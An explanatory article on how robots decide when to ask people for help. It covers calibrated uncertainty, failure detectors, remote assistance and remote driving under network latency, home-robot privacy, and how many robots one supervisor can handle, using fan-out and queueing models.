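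If *q* is 0.8, the robot keeps options that score 0.2 or more. The plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal one 0.30, so the robot keeps both and asks which to use. KnowNo sets *q* slightly more strictly than step 3 does, so that the developers can be 99 percent confident that the guarantee holds for their particular 400 examples. Labelling those examples took 1.5 to 4 hours.

The guarantee is that, over many new situations of the same kind, the right option will be on the list at least 85 percent of the time. If the person who answers always chooses correctly, the robot will also end up with the right plan at least that often. That rate covers all situations together, and the robot may be right less often when it acts without asking. In tests in an office kitchen, KnowNo asked for help in 67 percent of trials and had the right plan in 87 percent. If all the wrong plans fell among the 33 percent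 of trials in which it did not ask, about two in five of its unaided plans would be wrong, and the guarantee would still hold.

Ren and colleagues also assume that the robot has identified the objects around it correctly and can carry out whatever it plans. In the kitchen, the robot completed only about three quarters of its tasks because its arm sometimes failed at a correctly planned step. For plans with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on the step where the model gave the right option its lowest score, so the guarantee covers the whole plan. *CoFineLLM* (2025), which retrains the language model, also calibrates on the lowest-scoring step.

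A more recent system, described in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), does not assume that the robot can do what it plans. The robot generates ten possible movements, predicts the result of each and describes it in words. A second model compares the descriptions with the instruction, and "none of the above" is always an option. If several descriptions remain, the robot asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over the arm. In a cup-sorting task, people had to help during about 6 percent of the robot's steps, compared with 10 percent when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16 percent when disagreement between several copies of the robot's software triggered the request for help. The 6 percent figure slightly understates the help needed, because a question counted as a single step however long the person took to answer.

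None of these guarantees holds in a new setting, as Derner notes. A company that calibrates its robots on a dry university campus can't assume the 85 percent holds in a snowy city centre. It has to label new examples there, which takes only a few hours, so there is little excuse for skipping it.

### Detectors for learned movement

Some newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. These models do not produce a list of plans for a person to choose from, and errors often build up as a gripper drifts off target. Developers therefore add a separate detector that monitors each attempt and estimates whether it will fail.

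Römer and colleagues built a detector that measures how widely the robot's proposed movements scatter and how unfamiliar the camera picture is. It raises an alarm only when both are high over a short period. They set the thresholds using only successful attempts, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one, because making a robot fail on purpose can damage it. Across five tasks, the detector caught about 91 percent of failures, on average less than a third of the way through the allotted time. It also raised an alarm in about 35 percent of successful attempts.

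That false alarm rate would overwhelm a supervisor. If a robot failed in 50 of 1,000 attempts, the detector would catch about 45 of the failures and raise about 330 false alarms, so seven in eight calls for help would be needless.

The detector also has a guarantee, but it limits only false alarms on successful attempts in familiar conditions, not missed failures. It doesn't apply to the version with the best results, because that version's threshold changes during an attempt in a way the proof does not cover. A version the proof does cover raised false alarms in 16 percent of successful attempts and caught 72 percent of failures. The choice between the two depends on *L*. The risk of dropping a spoon might justify using the version that raises fewer alarms, but the risk of dropping a kettle would not.

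Other detectors read the internal activity of the robot's model. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) found that the thresholds of one such detector, SAFE, became unreliable when the lighting, the objects or the wording of the instruction changed. Adding deliberately varied attempts to SAFE's training and calibration data helped. On one real robot model, its F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 0.41 to 0.54. But predicting failure every time would have scored 0.73 in the same test, because more than half of the attempts failed.

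*VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two signals because they catch different problems. One is better at detecting when a robot keeps repeating the same failed action.

A developer can also train the trigger on people's judgements of when help was needed. In *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025), an expert marked whether a robot needed help at each step of its attempts in a toy kitchen. The trained trigger called for help in 47 percent of the steps in failed attempts, compared with 12 percent for a conformal threshold on the same model's uncertainty. In successful attempts, the figures were 4.7 and 3.1 percent. A version trained only on whether each attempt succeeded needed much less labelling work, and it called for help in about 10 percent of the steps in failed attempts and under 1 percent in successful ones.

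### Learning when help is useful

A detector estimates *p*, the chance that the robot will fail, but not *e*, how effective human help would be. A robot that relies only on the detector may therefore waste a call when nobody can fix the problem. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to consider both *p* and *e*.

They used offline reinforcement learning, in which software learns from recordings which choices earn the most reward, without trying any out itself. The recordings came from 134 episodes in which a robot explored simulated tunnels and a person could guide it by placing points on a map. The reward rose when the robot explored new ground, and most when an alert led to help that got it moving. An alert reduced the reward if the help achieved nothing, or if nobody answered and the robot managed alone. The software also learned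 to predict how well the robot would progress unaided and how much a person would help. These two predictions correspond roughly to 1 − *p* and *e* in the cost rule.

The learned trigger was compared with a fixed rule that raised an alert when the robot moved less than 0.04 metres for more than 12 seconds, or when the explored area did not grow for 10 seconds. In simulation, with helpers modelled on experts, the robot explored 232 square metres using the learned trigger and 199 using the fixed rule. With helpers modelled on novices, it explored 217 and 190 square metres respectively. The simulated helpers always answered at once, which real people don't.

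The team then tested the triggers on 20 people, mostly novices, who supervised a four-legged Spot robot exploring an outdoor site. Each person did three 10-minute sessions in random order, one with no alerts, one with the fixed rule and one with the learned trigger. Throughout, they also had to check pictures of objects the robot had detected, so they could not simply watch it move.

| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned trigger |
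|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Area explored per alert (m²) | n/a | 49.8 | 73.1 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | n/a | 47% | 63% |
| Recovery time after an alert (seconds) | n/a | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Workload score (lower is easier) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |
| Usefulness of alerts, as rated by participants | n/a | 5.21 | 5.29 |

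With the learned trigger, people explored 14 percent more ground than with the fixed rule, received 37 percent fewer alerts and reported less workload. These differences were statistically significant, but those in recovery time, trust and perceived usefulness were not. Jiang and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted the fixed rule slightly more because its alerts came when they could see that the robot had stopped.

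The area explored is the most convincing result. Area per alert goes up automatically when a robot sends fewer alerts, and the robot might have made progress after some alerts without help. To check the second point, the team replayed 40 situations in simulation with and without a person's intervention, and help added 7.7 square metres of progress on average.

The study covered one robot, one site and a task in which the worst outcome was lost time. A robot trained on the same reward would learn nothing about risk to a child on the pavement, because the reward depends on the area explored and a near miss doesn't reduce that area. A delivery company could use the same method, but it would need recordings with enough near misses to learn from and a reward that includes harm to other people.

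### Asking passers-by

The nearest person who can help a robot is often a stranger. Carnegie Mellon University's CoBot robots carried packages between offices and guided visitors. They had no arms, so a CoBot that needed to take the lift asked whoever was nearest to press the button. If nobody was near, it emailed the whole office, according to MIT Technology Review's *Next Generation Robot Needs Your Help*. The designers also surveyed people in the building about where the robots should look for help. A CoBot would first wait by the lift for someone to come past, so that it did not disturb people at their desks unnecessarily.

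This worked for tens of thousands of hours in a building full of computer scientists, who knew the robots and sometimes received parcels from them. Strangers on a street have less reason to help. They may answer with a gesture that the robot can't interpret, argue about who should help, or lose their temper. Even a refusal can be hard for the software to recognise.

A company pays nothing for a passer-by's time, but if *c* is set to zero, the cost rule makes the robot ask strangers constantly. A fair calculation would value a stranger's time at least as highly as a supervisor's. The robot can ask any passer-by to move a bicycle or press a button, but it shouldn't ask one to judge whether a road is safe for it to cross. Strangers aren't trained for that or responsible for the result, and some may give a wrong answer as a joke.

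The wording of a request affects whether people help and whether they do the right thing. "Assistance required" doesn't tell a passer-by what to do. "I can't reach the lift button. Could you press 'up' for me, please?" gives the reason and the exact action. In experiments with robots, explanations and politeness both made people more willing to help. In a crowd, the robot should turn to one person, since otherwise everybody may wait for somebody else. It should avoid asking children and people with their hands full.

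A remote supervisor needs a different message, because they can't see the street and may have been dealing with another robot seconds earlier. A good one might read: "Bicycles block the pavement. Go back and use Hill Street (4 minutes longer), or wait? Waiting until you answer." It includes choices the robot can carry out and what happens if there is no reply. KnowNo similarly builds its questions from the options left on its list.

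### Confident errors

A robot that is wrong but confident doesn't ask for help. Suppose the robot at the bicycles estimates that trying to squeeze past has a 0.1 percent chance of failure, when the true chance is 30 percent. A call costing $0.80 would save $10.80 on average, but the robot drives on because its estimate is far below the 2.2 percent threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 percent would catch this error, but the robot would then call at nearly every obstacle.

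Such errors are common in robots that learn their movements. Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, used simulated tasks to test whether OpenVLA, a widely used vision-language-action model, was less confident in attempts that went on to fail. When one failed and one successful attempt were picked at random, OpenVLA was less confident in the failed one 45 percent of the time, no better than the 50 percent expected by chance. Training on successes and failures raised the figure to about 74 percent, but the robot's success rate fell from 58 to 55 percent.

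A check from outside the robot's own model can catch some of the errors that the robot's confidence estimate misses. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which combines two checks. One measures whether the robot's successive plans agree with each other, and the other uses a separate vision-language model to judge from video whether the task is progressing. If a robot steadily pushes a chair towards the wrong wall, its plans are perfectly consistent, so only the video check could catch the error. But Römer and colleagues object that such video checks are slow and raise an alarm only once the error is visible. That may be soon enough when a robot is pushing a chair, but it is too late when a robot is at a kerb. The vision-language model can also miss the same errors as the robot's own model.

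An operating company can measure how often its robots make serious errors without asking for help by having supervisors check randomly chosen moments when a robot did not ask. If supervisors find five serious errors in 1,000 checks, a serious error occurs in about one in 200 of these moments. The checks have to be random because, if the robot's software chooses which moments to send, it will leave out errors made with high confidence.

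## What a remote supervisor sees and can do

When a remote supervisor receives a request for help, the robot has already been at the scene for a while, and the supervisor has to understand an unfamiliar street from a few pictures. The supervisor then has to choose an action that this particular robot can perform and check that it works before taking the next call.

### One intervention, step by step

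The delivery robot that met the fallen bicycles can serve as an example, with invented but plausible times.

1. The alert arrives. The supervisor opens it and sees the robot's question, its position on a map and a live picture (2 seconds).
2. The supervisor reads the scene: the bicycles, the width left on the pavement, the people nearby (8 seconds).
3. The supervisor chooses an action, in this case the detour by Hill Street (5 seconds).
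4. The robot checks the instruction against its map and sensors, then carries it out or refuses. It would refuse if, say, its map did not cover Hill Street.
5. Autonomy resumes. The supervisor watches the robot turn the corner and closes the request.

Understanding the scene takes longest because the supervisor usually starts with no knowledge of it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the robotaxi company's remote staff do not continuously monitor any vehicle. About 70 of them are on duty for 3,000 cars, which is too few to watch every car continuously. A recording of the last ten seconds would help, since a still picture of bicycles on the ground doesn't show whether they have just fallen or have been there all morning.

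A camera picture also doesn't show what the robot has got wrong. A robot that has mistaken its position and one whose path is blocked may both look as if they are standing in an empty corridor for no reason. At the University of Bonn, Muszynski, Stückler and Behnke built a tablet interface that draws the robot's current laser measurements on top of its map (*Adjustable Autonomy for Mobile Teleoperation of Personal Service Robots*). If the measured walls don't line up with the map, the robot has mistaken its position. If they do, an experienced user can look for the obstacle blocking its path.

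Handing back control can fail without anyone noticing, because the supervisor may think the robot has resumed while it is waiting for another command. Sherwood News' *A day in the life of an Nvidia-backed food-delivery robot* describes one of Serve Robotics' machines dropping off a Los Angeles pavement into a bed of mulch in 2024. Passers-by lifted it back, and it stood still for at least five minutes. The reporter could not tell whether it was stuck, waiting for a person or waiting for its next order. A supervisor needs a screen that shows which of these is happening, and should probably keep the request open until the robot has moved some distance by itself.

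### Where supervisors look

A supervisor who watches several robots continuously has to notice trouble without an alert, so it matters what draws their attention. Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, tracked the gaze of 12 novices as each watched eight minutes of recorded video. The video showed two robots, each a wheeled base with one arm, working separately in a kitchen, a living room or a hallway. The screen showed six camera views, three for each robot, from the ceiling, its head and its gripper. Afterwards, the software replayed some of the moments when a participant's eyes had moved and prompted the participant to explain why.

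Zhou and colleagues calculated an attraction score for each kind of robot activity. The score is the activity's share of the glances that moved from one robot to the other, divided by its share of the time. If a robot spends 10 percent of the session gripping things and receives 20 percent of the glances while doing so, gripping scores 2. Fine movements of the arm and gripper scored above 1, as did actions with a clear goal. Driving and standing idle scored below 1.

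This is awkward for delivery companies, whose robots mostly drive and often stand still when they are in trouble. One participant reported getting bored when a robot became stuck, and paying attention again when it seemed to find a new object. The participants had no experience and nothing to intervene in, so the experiment doesn't show that a working supervisor would miss a stranded robot. They also had to talk to the robots aloud, which may have changed where they looked. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on supervisors noticing a motionless picture when the software could flag the stranded robot.

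The participants agreed only modestly about which actions deserved a glance. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), all twelve together scored 0.24, while the groups of four who watched the same setting scored between 0.54 and 0.70. Which actions draw attention therefore seems to depend a good deal on the job the robots are doing. However, everyone saw a different stretch of video, so Zhou and colleagues could not separate the effect of the person from that of the footage. Participants also said their attention drifted when they couldn't tell what a robot was trying to do. Adding a caption such as "waiting for the lift" might help and take almost no effort.

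### Levels of command

After understanding the scene, the supervisor has to decide how much of the work to take over. The Bonn interface offers three levels of control: composing a whole task, choosing a single skill and moving the robot's body directly. Setting a path falls between choosing a skill and moving the body directly.

| Level | What the supervisor does | What the robot still does | What the connection must carry | Skill and attention |
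|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a goal | Selects "fetch a drink from the kitchen" | Orders the steps, drives, finds and grips the drink | A few short messages | Little skill; an occasional glance |
| Choosing a skill | Touches a bottle in the picture | Plans and makes the grip | A recent picture and one command | Must know what the robot can do; attention at the start and end |
| Setting a path | Places points on a map or picture | Steers between them, sets the speed, brakes | Occasional pictures and a few points | Must judge gaps and surfaces; attention at each stretch |
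| Moving the body directly | Steers with joysticks | Sometimes only brakes for obstacles | Continuous video and commands, with little delay | Practice and full attention throughout |

A robot that sends a 200-kilobyte still picture every five seconds needs about 0.3 megabits per second. A single video stream might need 3, and a remote driver usually wants more than one camera. A robot in a basement car park may therefore be able to receive a new goal even when its connection is too weak for anyone to drive it out remotely.

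Supervisors normally start at the highest level that might work and move down when it fails. In *Mobile Teleoperation Interfaces for Domestic Service Robots*, Schwarz, Stückler and Behnke give an example from the 2012 RoboCup robotics competition, in which the robot did all the gripping and driving. A user sent the robot to another room for a particular drink, but the drink was not there. The user then switched to the skill level, saw in the live picture which other drinks the robot had recognised on the table, and selected one.

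Direct control does not always work best, even when the person is attentive. Muszynski and colleagues cite two earlier experiments. In the navigation experiment, robots performed best under direct control as long as a person supervised them constantly. In the gripping experiment, people did best when they specified the final grip and let the robot work out the movement. The results probably differ because gripping involves more things to control. A person can drive a wheeled robot with two thumbs, but positioning and closing one robot hand with the Bonn tablet takes four on-screen joysticks and a slider.

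### Advice and remote driving

Waymo's practice is a clear case of remote assistance. The car requests specific information, a person gives advice, and the driving software can use or reject it. Other robotaxi companies described similar arrangements to US Senator Edward Markey, who wrote to seven self-driving vehicle companies in February 2026. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, based on the companies' replies, quotes Zoox's assurance that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk".

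A robot's ability to reject advice protects against some supervisor mistakes. If a supervisor suggests passing an obstacle on the left and a cyclist comes up on that side, the robot can detect the cyclist and wait. The protection is much weaker when the supervisor wrongly answers a question from the robot. A robot asks whether an object is an empty box because its software can't tell, so it has little basis for rejecting a wrong "yes". A Waymo car that relied on a wrong answer illegally passed a stopped school bus, as a later section describes.

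Tesla told Markey that its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour (16 km/h). The cap limits the damage in a collision and the distance the car covers before the remote driver's commands take effect.

Coco Robotics has been the best-known example of remote driving among delivery companies. In 2024, remote operators piloted its robots with Xbox controllers, according to Sherwood News. *DoorDash and Coco deploy robot fleet with remote operators for urban delivery* (Buntz, 2025) describes pilots who watched the camera feeds and took control at busy junctions and construction zones. In February 2026, the company launched a new model, Coco 2, and called it a shift "from human-guided robotics to full autonomy" (Coco Robotics, 2026). *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets* (Jones, 2026) also reports that Coco 2 runs autonomously rather than relying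 on remote drivers.

Coco seems to have moved from routine remote driving towards autonomy, but how much human driving remains is unknown. The launch announcement doesn't give the new model's share of the fleet or explain what happens when one gets stuck. As late as June 2026, the chief executive's biography on Coco Robotics' *We’re Building the City of the Future* still described the company's robots as "human-piloted", though companies often forget to update such pages. In October, *Deliveroo to roll out delivery robots in five UK locations* (Young, 2026) reported that the Coco robots bound for Britain use an AI navigation system, which doesn't rule out a person taking over now and then.

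Remote drivers may need to perform better with Coco 2 than with earlier models, because the new robot can leave the pavement and use roads and bike lanes at up to 13 miles per hour (21 km/h) where the law allows it.

### Why delay harms driving more than advice

Markey asked the companies how much latency their connections had. Their replies concern robotaxis and other road vehicles, but they are useful for service robots too, because many of those also depend on mobile networks.

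| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms | Not stated |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms | Not stated |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not stated |
| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms to it | Not stated |
| Zoox | Not stated | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | None provided | None provided |

Waymo's figures are medians, so half of its messages take longer. Tesla gave no figures, which is the most regrettable omission because it is the company in the table that told Markey its staff can drive.

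A remote driver faces a delay in both directions. The round trip takes about 380 milliseconds for Motional. If both directions take equally long, it takes about 300 milliseconds for Waymo's US staff and 500 for those abroad. A car at Tesla's limit of 10 miles per hour travels 2.2 metres in 500 milliseconds. If each direction took May Mobility's worst-case 500 milliseconds, the round trip would take one second and the same car would travel 4.5 metres. A one-second round trip would lengthen the stopping distance of Dilly, the grocery robot in Seoul, from nearly 12 metres to nearly 15.

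Delay also makes steering unstable. Suppose a robot drifts towards the kerb and its driver steers away. For the next half second the picture still shows it drifting, so the driver steers harder. By the time the picture catches up, the robot has turned too far the other way, and the driver overcorrects again. Experienced drivers avoid this by making a small movement and waiting for the result, as the people operating Sheridan and Ferrell's remote arm did. But a robot that keeps stopping to wait is slow and may block the pavement.

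When a supervisor only gives advice, latency just delays the answer. The supervisor in the bicycle case took 15 seconds to reply. Moving that person abroad would add 0.2 seconds at Waymo's latencies, or just over 1 percent. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey treats the longer delay as a serious objection to Waymo's overseas staff, but the research it cites, by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues, is about remote driving, which it suggests a latency of 300 milliseconds can make dangerous. The office acknowledges that nobody has established a dangerous latency for remote assistance. Its other objections to overseas staff, such as their lack of US driving licences, don't depend on latency.

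A supervisor's advice can go out of date, mostly because people take time to think. Bicycles blocking the pavement will almost certainly still be there after 15 seconds, so "go round by Hill Street" remains good advice. "The road is clear" is unreliable after the same delay, which is also the weakness of approving road crossings remotely. Supervisors can therefore safely give advice about things that change slowly, such as a closed pavement or an object the robot can't identify.

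Delay can also build up in the software. The Bonn tablet app could not discard outdated messages, so it needed a good wireless connection to work properly. On a poor connection, old pictures can queue up, and the supervisor then steers using an outdated view. Showing the age of each picture would at least warn the supervisor.

### Losing the connection

A robot that drives itself may be able to finish its delivery after its connection fails if nothing goes wrong, but its remote supervisor can't stop it or answer a call for help. A remotely driven robot has to detect that the connection is gone and then stop unless its own software can take over.

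Robots usually detect a lost connection with a timer that restarts whenever a message arrives. On a working connection where messages normally take 120 milliseconds and occasionally take 500, the robot will sometimes receive nothing for roughly 0.4 seconds. A shorter time limit would cause needless stops, but with a limit of one second, a robot at 10 miles per hour would travel 4.5 metres on an old command before it started to brake. Onboard obstacle avoidance makes the wait less dangerous, and Muszynski and colleagues included it in direct control partly for this reason. Their robot slows down if the user drives it towards an obstacle, but the user can switch this protection off with a button, which removes the main safeguard against a bad connection.

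Several companies that replied to Markey design their vehicles to reach a "minimal risk condition" when help doesn't arrive in time, typically by pulling over to the side of the road. His office points out that this assumes the vehicle can pull over without human guidance. A car that called for help because it couldn't interpret flashing lights and traffic cones may also be unable to detect where the side of the road is.

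The problem is simpler for a pavement robot, which can usually stop where it is. But it shouldn't stop halfway across a road, on tram tracks, in a lift doorway, or on a pavement so narrow that a wheelchair user would have to go into the road to pass. Designers can mark these places on the map as areas the robot must leave before it stops. They can also have the robot check, before it enters one, that its connection is working and that it can get out the other side without help. If the connection fails halfway across a road, continuing to the far kerb at walking pace is normally safer than stopping, provided the robot's own sensors show that the way is clear.

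Stopping is even harder for a robot on two legs. A wheeled robot can cut power to its motors and stay where it is, but a walking robot that does the same falls over. 1X's humanoid home robot, NEO, weighs just under 66 pounds (30 kilograms) according to OODA Loop's *1X NEO*, enough to hurt a toddler or break a glass table. To stop safely, it has to do something like sit down or stand still under power, and also put down whatever it is carrying.

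### Remote help inside the home

When a robot works at home, the images that help a remote supervisor also expose the residents' private lives. In the Bonn design, the resident is the one using the tablet, so no stranger needs to see the images. NEO depends on outside help. DroneXL (2025) reported that Bernt Børnich, chief executive of NEO's maker, acknowledged in October 2025 that teleoperators would do "much of the work" at first. Owners can schedule a session in which an operator guides NEO through a chore it doesn't yet know, according to the trade publication The Robot Report. Data from homes also helps train NEO's software, according to eWeek's *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026*, so people or systems other than the operator may receive it too.

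1X promises several safeguards. Owners choose when an operator may take control, and must consent each time one connects. They can end a session at any time, and lights on the robot's head change colour when a person is operating it. The company can blur people's faces, and owners can mark no-go zones for the robot.

These measures address the most obvious worries but leave some gaps. Blurring faces does not hide a bank statement on the table or a box of pills by the bed, and if a robot stays out of the bedroom, its camera may still show the inside from the landing. The owner gives consent, but a babysitter or visiting friend does not, and may not know what the coloured lights mean. Blurring also makes some tasks harder, because an operator passing someone a hot drink has good reason to look at their face.

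Higher-level commands could also protect privacy. An operator who moves NEO's arms directly needs continuous video of the room, but one who only chooses which object to pick up could work from a cropped picture of the table. Each skill the robot learns to perform by itself therefore reduces what a stranger needs to see, though this protects privacy only if the company sends less video.

Some in the industry expect customers to accept the trade. Kyle Vogt, who is building a home robot at The Bot Company, argued that consumers sometimes accept a loss of privacy more readily than expected, citing Airbnb and Uber as examples, according to The Robot Report. He may be right about buyers, but bystanders on the street may feel differently. CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve* (2026) reports on two class actions that accuse the companies, so far without proof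 in court, of illegally collecting private biometric information, which can include face scans.

It is much less clear how households use NEO's remote help than how 1X intends them to use it. 1X advertised first deliveries to homes in 2026. Accounts available in August of that year differ. Contrary Research's *1X* reports that the company was already starting its first consumer deployments, while OODA Loop reports that it planned to reach its first private US customers by the end of the year. Both could be true if the early deployments were trials. The demonstrations in 2025 give some idea of how long an operator might spend looking into a home. NEO took two minutes to fold a sweater and five to load three glasses and some dishes into a dishwasher, according to DroneXL. At that speed, clearing up after a family dinner could take most of an hour, with a stranger watching the kitchen by camera.

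## How many robots one person can supervise

The operator ratio is the number of robots assigned to one supervisor on duty. It depends on how long the robots can work without help, how long each piece of help takes, and how often several robots need help at once. A supervisor who answers a short question now and then can cover many robots, but an operator who spends an hour moving a home robot's arms to tidy up can't help any other robot during that hour.

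### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

Neglect time is the average time a person can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is the average time a person then needs to bring the robot back to full performance. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define both terms this way. Two of the field's founders, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, had already combined them into fan-out, an estimate of how many robots one person can run at once:

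fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise, is the time a robot runs between problems divided by the time the person takes to solve one, plus 1. The fraction is the number of other robots the person can help while the first one runs alone, and the 1 is the first robot. If a delivery robot runs for two hours (7,200 seconds) between problems and each problem takes 90 seconds to solve, fan-out is 7,200 / 90 + 1, or 81 robots.

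Measured neglect time depends on what performance counts as acceptable. A company that tolerates a robot standing still for ten minutes will measure a longer neglect time than one that doesn't. Slowing the robots down also raises neglect time, because they take longer to reach the next obstacle. Olsen and Goodrich point out that this is no improvement if the aim is to arrive quickly.

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood used a simulation to measure how many robots one person could keep busy. Participants raced for cash prizes to find ten targets in a maze. Each had 18 robots, far more than they could use at once, and the researchers counted how many were moving on average. The average was about 1.5 with robots that stopped at the first obstacle, 2.9 with robots that bounced off obstacles, and 5.1 with robots that planned a path around them. In a less cluttered maze, the average for the path-planning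 robots rose to 9.1. The surroundings mattered almost as much as the software, so a ratio measured on a quiet campus is a poor guide to the ratio on a crowded high street.

Researchers still use the formula. *FleetScape* (2026) used it to choose the size of a drone fleet for an experiment, after pilot studies showed that a person needed about 5 seconds to relaunch a charged drone, 38 to take manual control and 51 to plan a new route.

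### Why fan-out overstates capacity

Crandall and colleagues call fan-out an upper bound. It assumes that the robots are independent and that the supervisor moves from one to the next at exactly the right moment.

People don't leave robots alone for as long as they could. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by placing simulated robots at random and timing them until they got stuck. Participants consistently left the robots alone for less time than this, because they saw dead ends coming and stepped in early, or didn't trust the robots to sort out small problems. The simulated robots never crashed, so participants probably trusted them more than they would trust robots on a street.

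Interaction time grows with the number of robots. The supervisor has to work out which robot needs attention, then recall where it is and what it was doing, before starting on the problem. When Olsen and Wood slowed one type of robot, participants kept 4.4 of them moving instead of 1.8, but the estimated effort for each interaction rose by about 40 percent.

The largest correction to the formula is for the time robots spend waiting for the supervisor. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) had 12 people each supervise four simulated military drones. They added two kinds of waiting to the formula: the time a drone waits while the supervisor deals with another drone, and the time before the supervisor notices that anything is wrong.

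fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

Including waiting time lowered predicted capacity by 36 to 67 percent, depending on how much the software helped. The drop was 36 percent with the most automated version, which acted unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting, 63 percent in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are weak evidence, but it is hard to doubt that waiting lowers capacity. In the delivery example, an average wait of 90 seconds would cut fan-out from 81 to 41.

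An alert from the robot removes most of the unnoticed waiting, except when the robot is confidently wrong.

Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, also finds the older models too optimistic and argues that their variables mix up what a robot can do with how a person behaves. For example, a nervous supervisor shortens neglect time even when the robot hasn't changed.

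Dividing the work between supervisors can reduce the time and attention lost to switching. In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people supervised twelve robots that were practising handling objects. One stayed at a remote-control station and took over robots in difficulty. The other walked among the robots, called for takeovers and reset the objects. That is only six robots per person, but robots learning a new task need far more help than robots repeating a familiar route.

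### Help requests as a queue

Fan-out describes averages, so it doesn't show how long a robot blocking a doorway will wait for its operator to become free. From measurements on a single robot arm, *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten such arms would keep one operator busy between 8.5 and 30.8 percent of the time, depending on the task. It warns that these averages set no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can estimate the waits.

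Suppose one supervisor covers 20 delivery robots. Each asks for help once in two hours on average, and a request takes 90 seconds to handle. The supervisor receives 10 requests an hour, which take 15 minutes in total, and so is busy 25 percent of the time. For a simple queue with one server,

mean wait = handling time × busy share / (1 − busy share),

which gives 90 × 0.25 / 0.75, or 30 seconds. Three quarters of the requests get an immediate answer, and the rest wait two minutes on average.

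If requests quadruple, perhaps because of snow, the supervisor receives 40 an hour, which take the full 60 minutes to handle. In this model, the queue then keeps growing for as long as requests arrive at that rate. Even at three times the normal rate, when the supervisor is still free for a quarter of the hour, the mean wait is nine times as long as normal.

The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and independently of one another, and that handling times vary a good deal, with many short requests and a few long ones. (If every request took exactly 90 seconds, the mean wait would be half as long.) It also assumes that the supervisor answers requests in order of arrival and never slows down or leaves the desk. Finally, it assumes that robots in the queue don't reduce the number of new requests. This is wrong for a small fleet, because a robot already waiting for help doesn't send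 another request. The last column of the table corrects for this.

| Each robot asks once in | Requests per hour | Supervisor busy | Mean wait, unlimited source | Mean wait, fleet of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 10 | 25% | 30 seconds | 27 seconds |
| 1 hour | 20 | 50% | 1.5 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| 40 minutes | 30 | 75% | 4.5 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 40 | 100% | Grows without limit | 4.2 minutes |

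In the bottom row, the real queue stops growing because so many robots are already in it. About three of the 20 are out of action at any moment, and the supervisor is busy about 84 percent of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed markedly worse when they were busy more than 70 percent of the time, so the supervisor would probably take longer to handle each robot, making the queue worse.

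The same robots can justify very different operator ratios. Fan-out allows 81 robots per supervisor. Limiting the supervisor's busy time to 70 percent allows 56, with a mean wait of about three and a half minutes. Keeping the mean wait to 30 seconds allows 20. A company that quotes a ratio without a waiting time omits the figure that matters to people blocked by a robot waiting for help.

### Choosing which robot to help first

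Supervisors don't have to handle tasks in the order they arrive. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) warn in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* that failing to attend to urgent tasks in time can be catastrophic. They studied how software could help people choose which task to attend to.

Suppose that 30 requests arrive in an hour and one in ten is urgent, for instance because a robot is blocking a fire exit. If the supervisor handles requests in order of arrival, each waits 4.5 minutes on average. If urgent requests go to the front of the queue, without interrupting the one in progress, they wait about 73 seconds and the others wait about 4.9 minutes. The overall average is unchanged because the priority rule adds no capacity. The rule still seems well worth using, since routine requests wait only 22 seconds longer.

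The rule works only if the system can identify urgent requests. If a robot doesn't detect that it is blocking a fire exit, its request will go to the back of the queue. A request may also become urgent while it waits, so the software should recheck the queue rather than sort each request once on arrival.

### Baemin's operator in Seoul

Woowa Brothers runs the South Korean delivery app Baemin and its grocery robot, Dilly. At the launch in February 2025, one operator supervised two or three robots. By December 2026, one could oversee more than 20, according to *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026). *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다* (변, 2026) reports ten or more robots per operator in April.

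At first, operators had to watch every robot continuously, but the company's system now assigns them a task only when a robot needs intervention. They have moved from being on the loop to giving help on request, so the new ratio doesn't mean that one person can watch 20 robots. The robots also improved. Lee reports that interventions per delivery fell to about an eighth of their initial level, roughly in line with the rise in the ratio.

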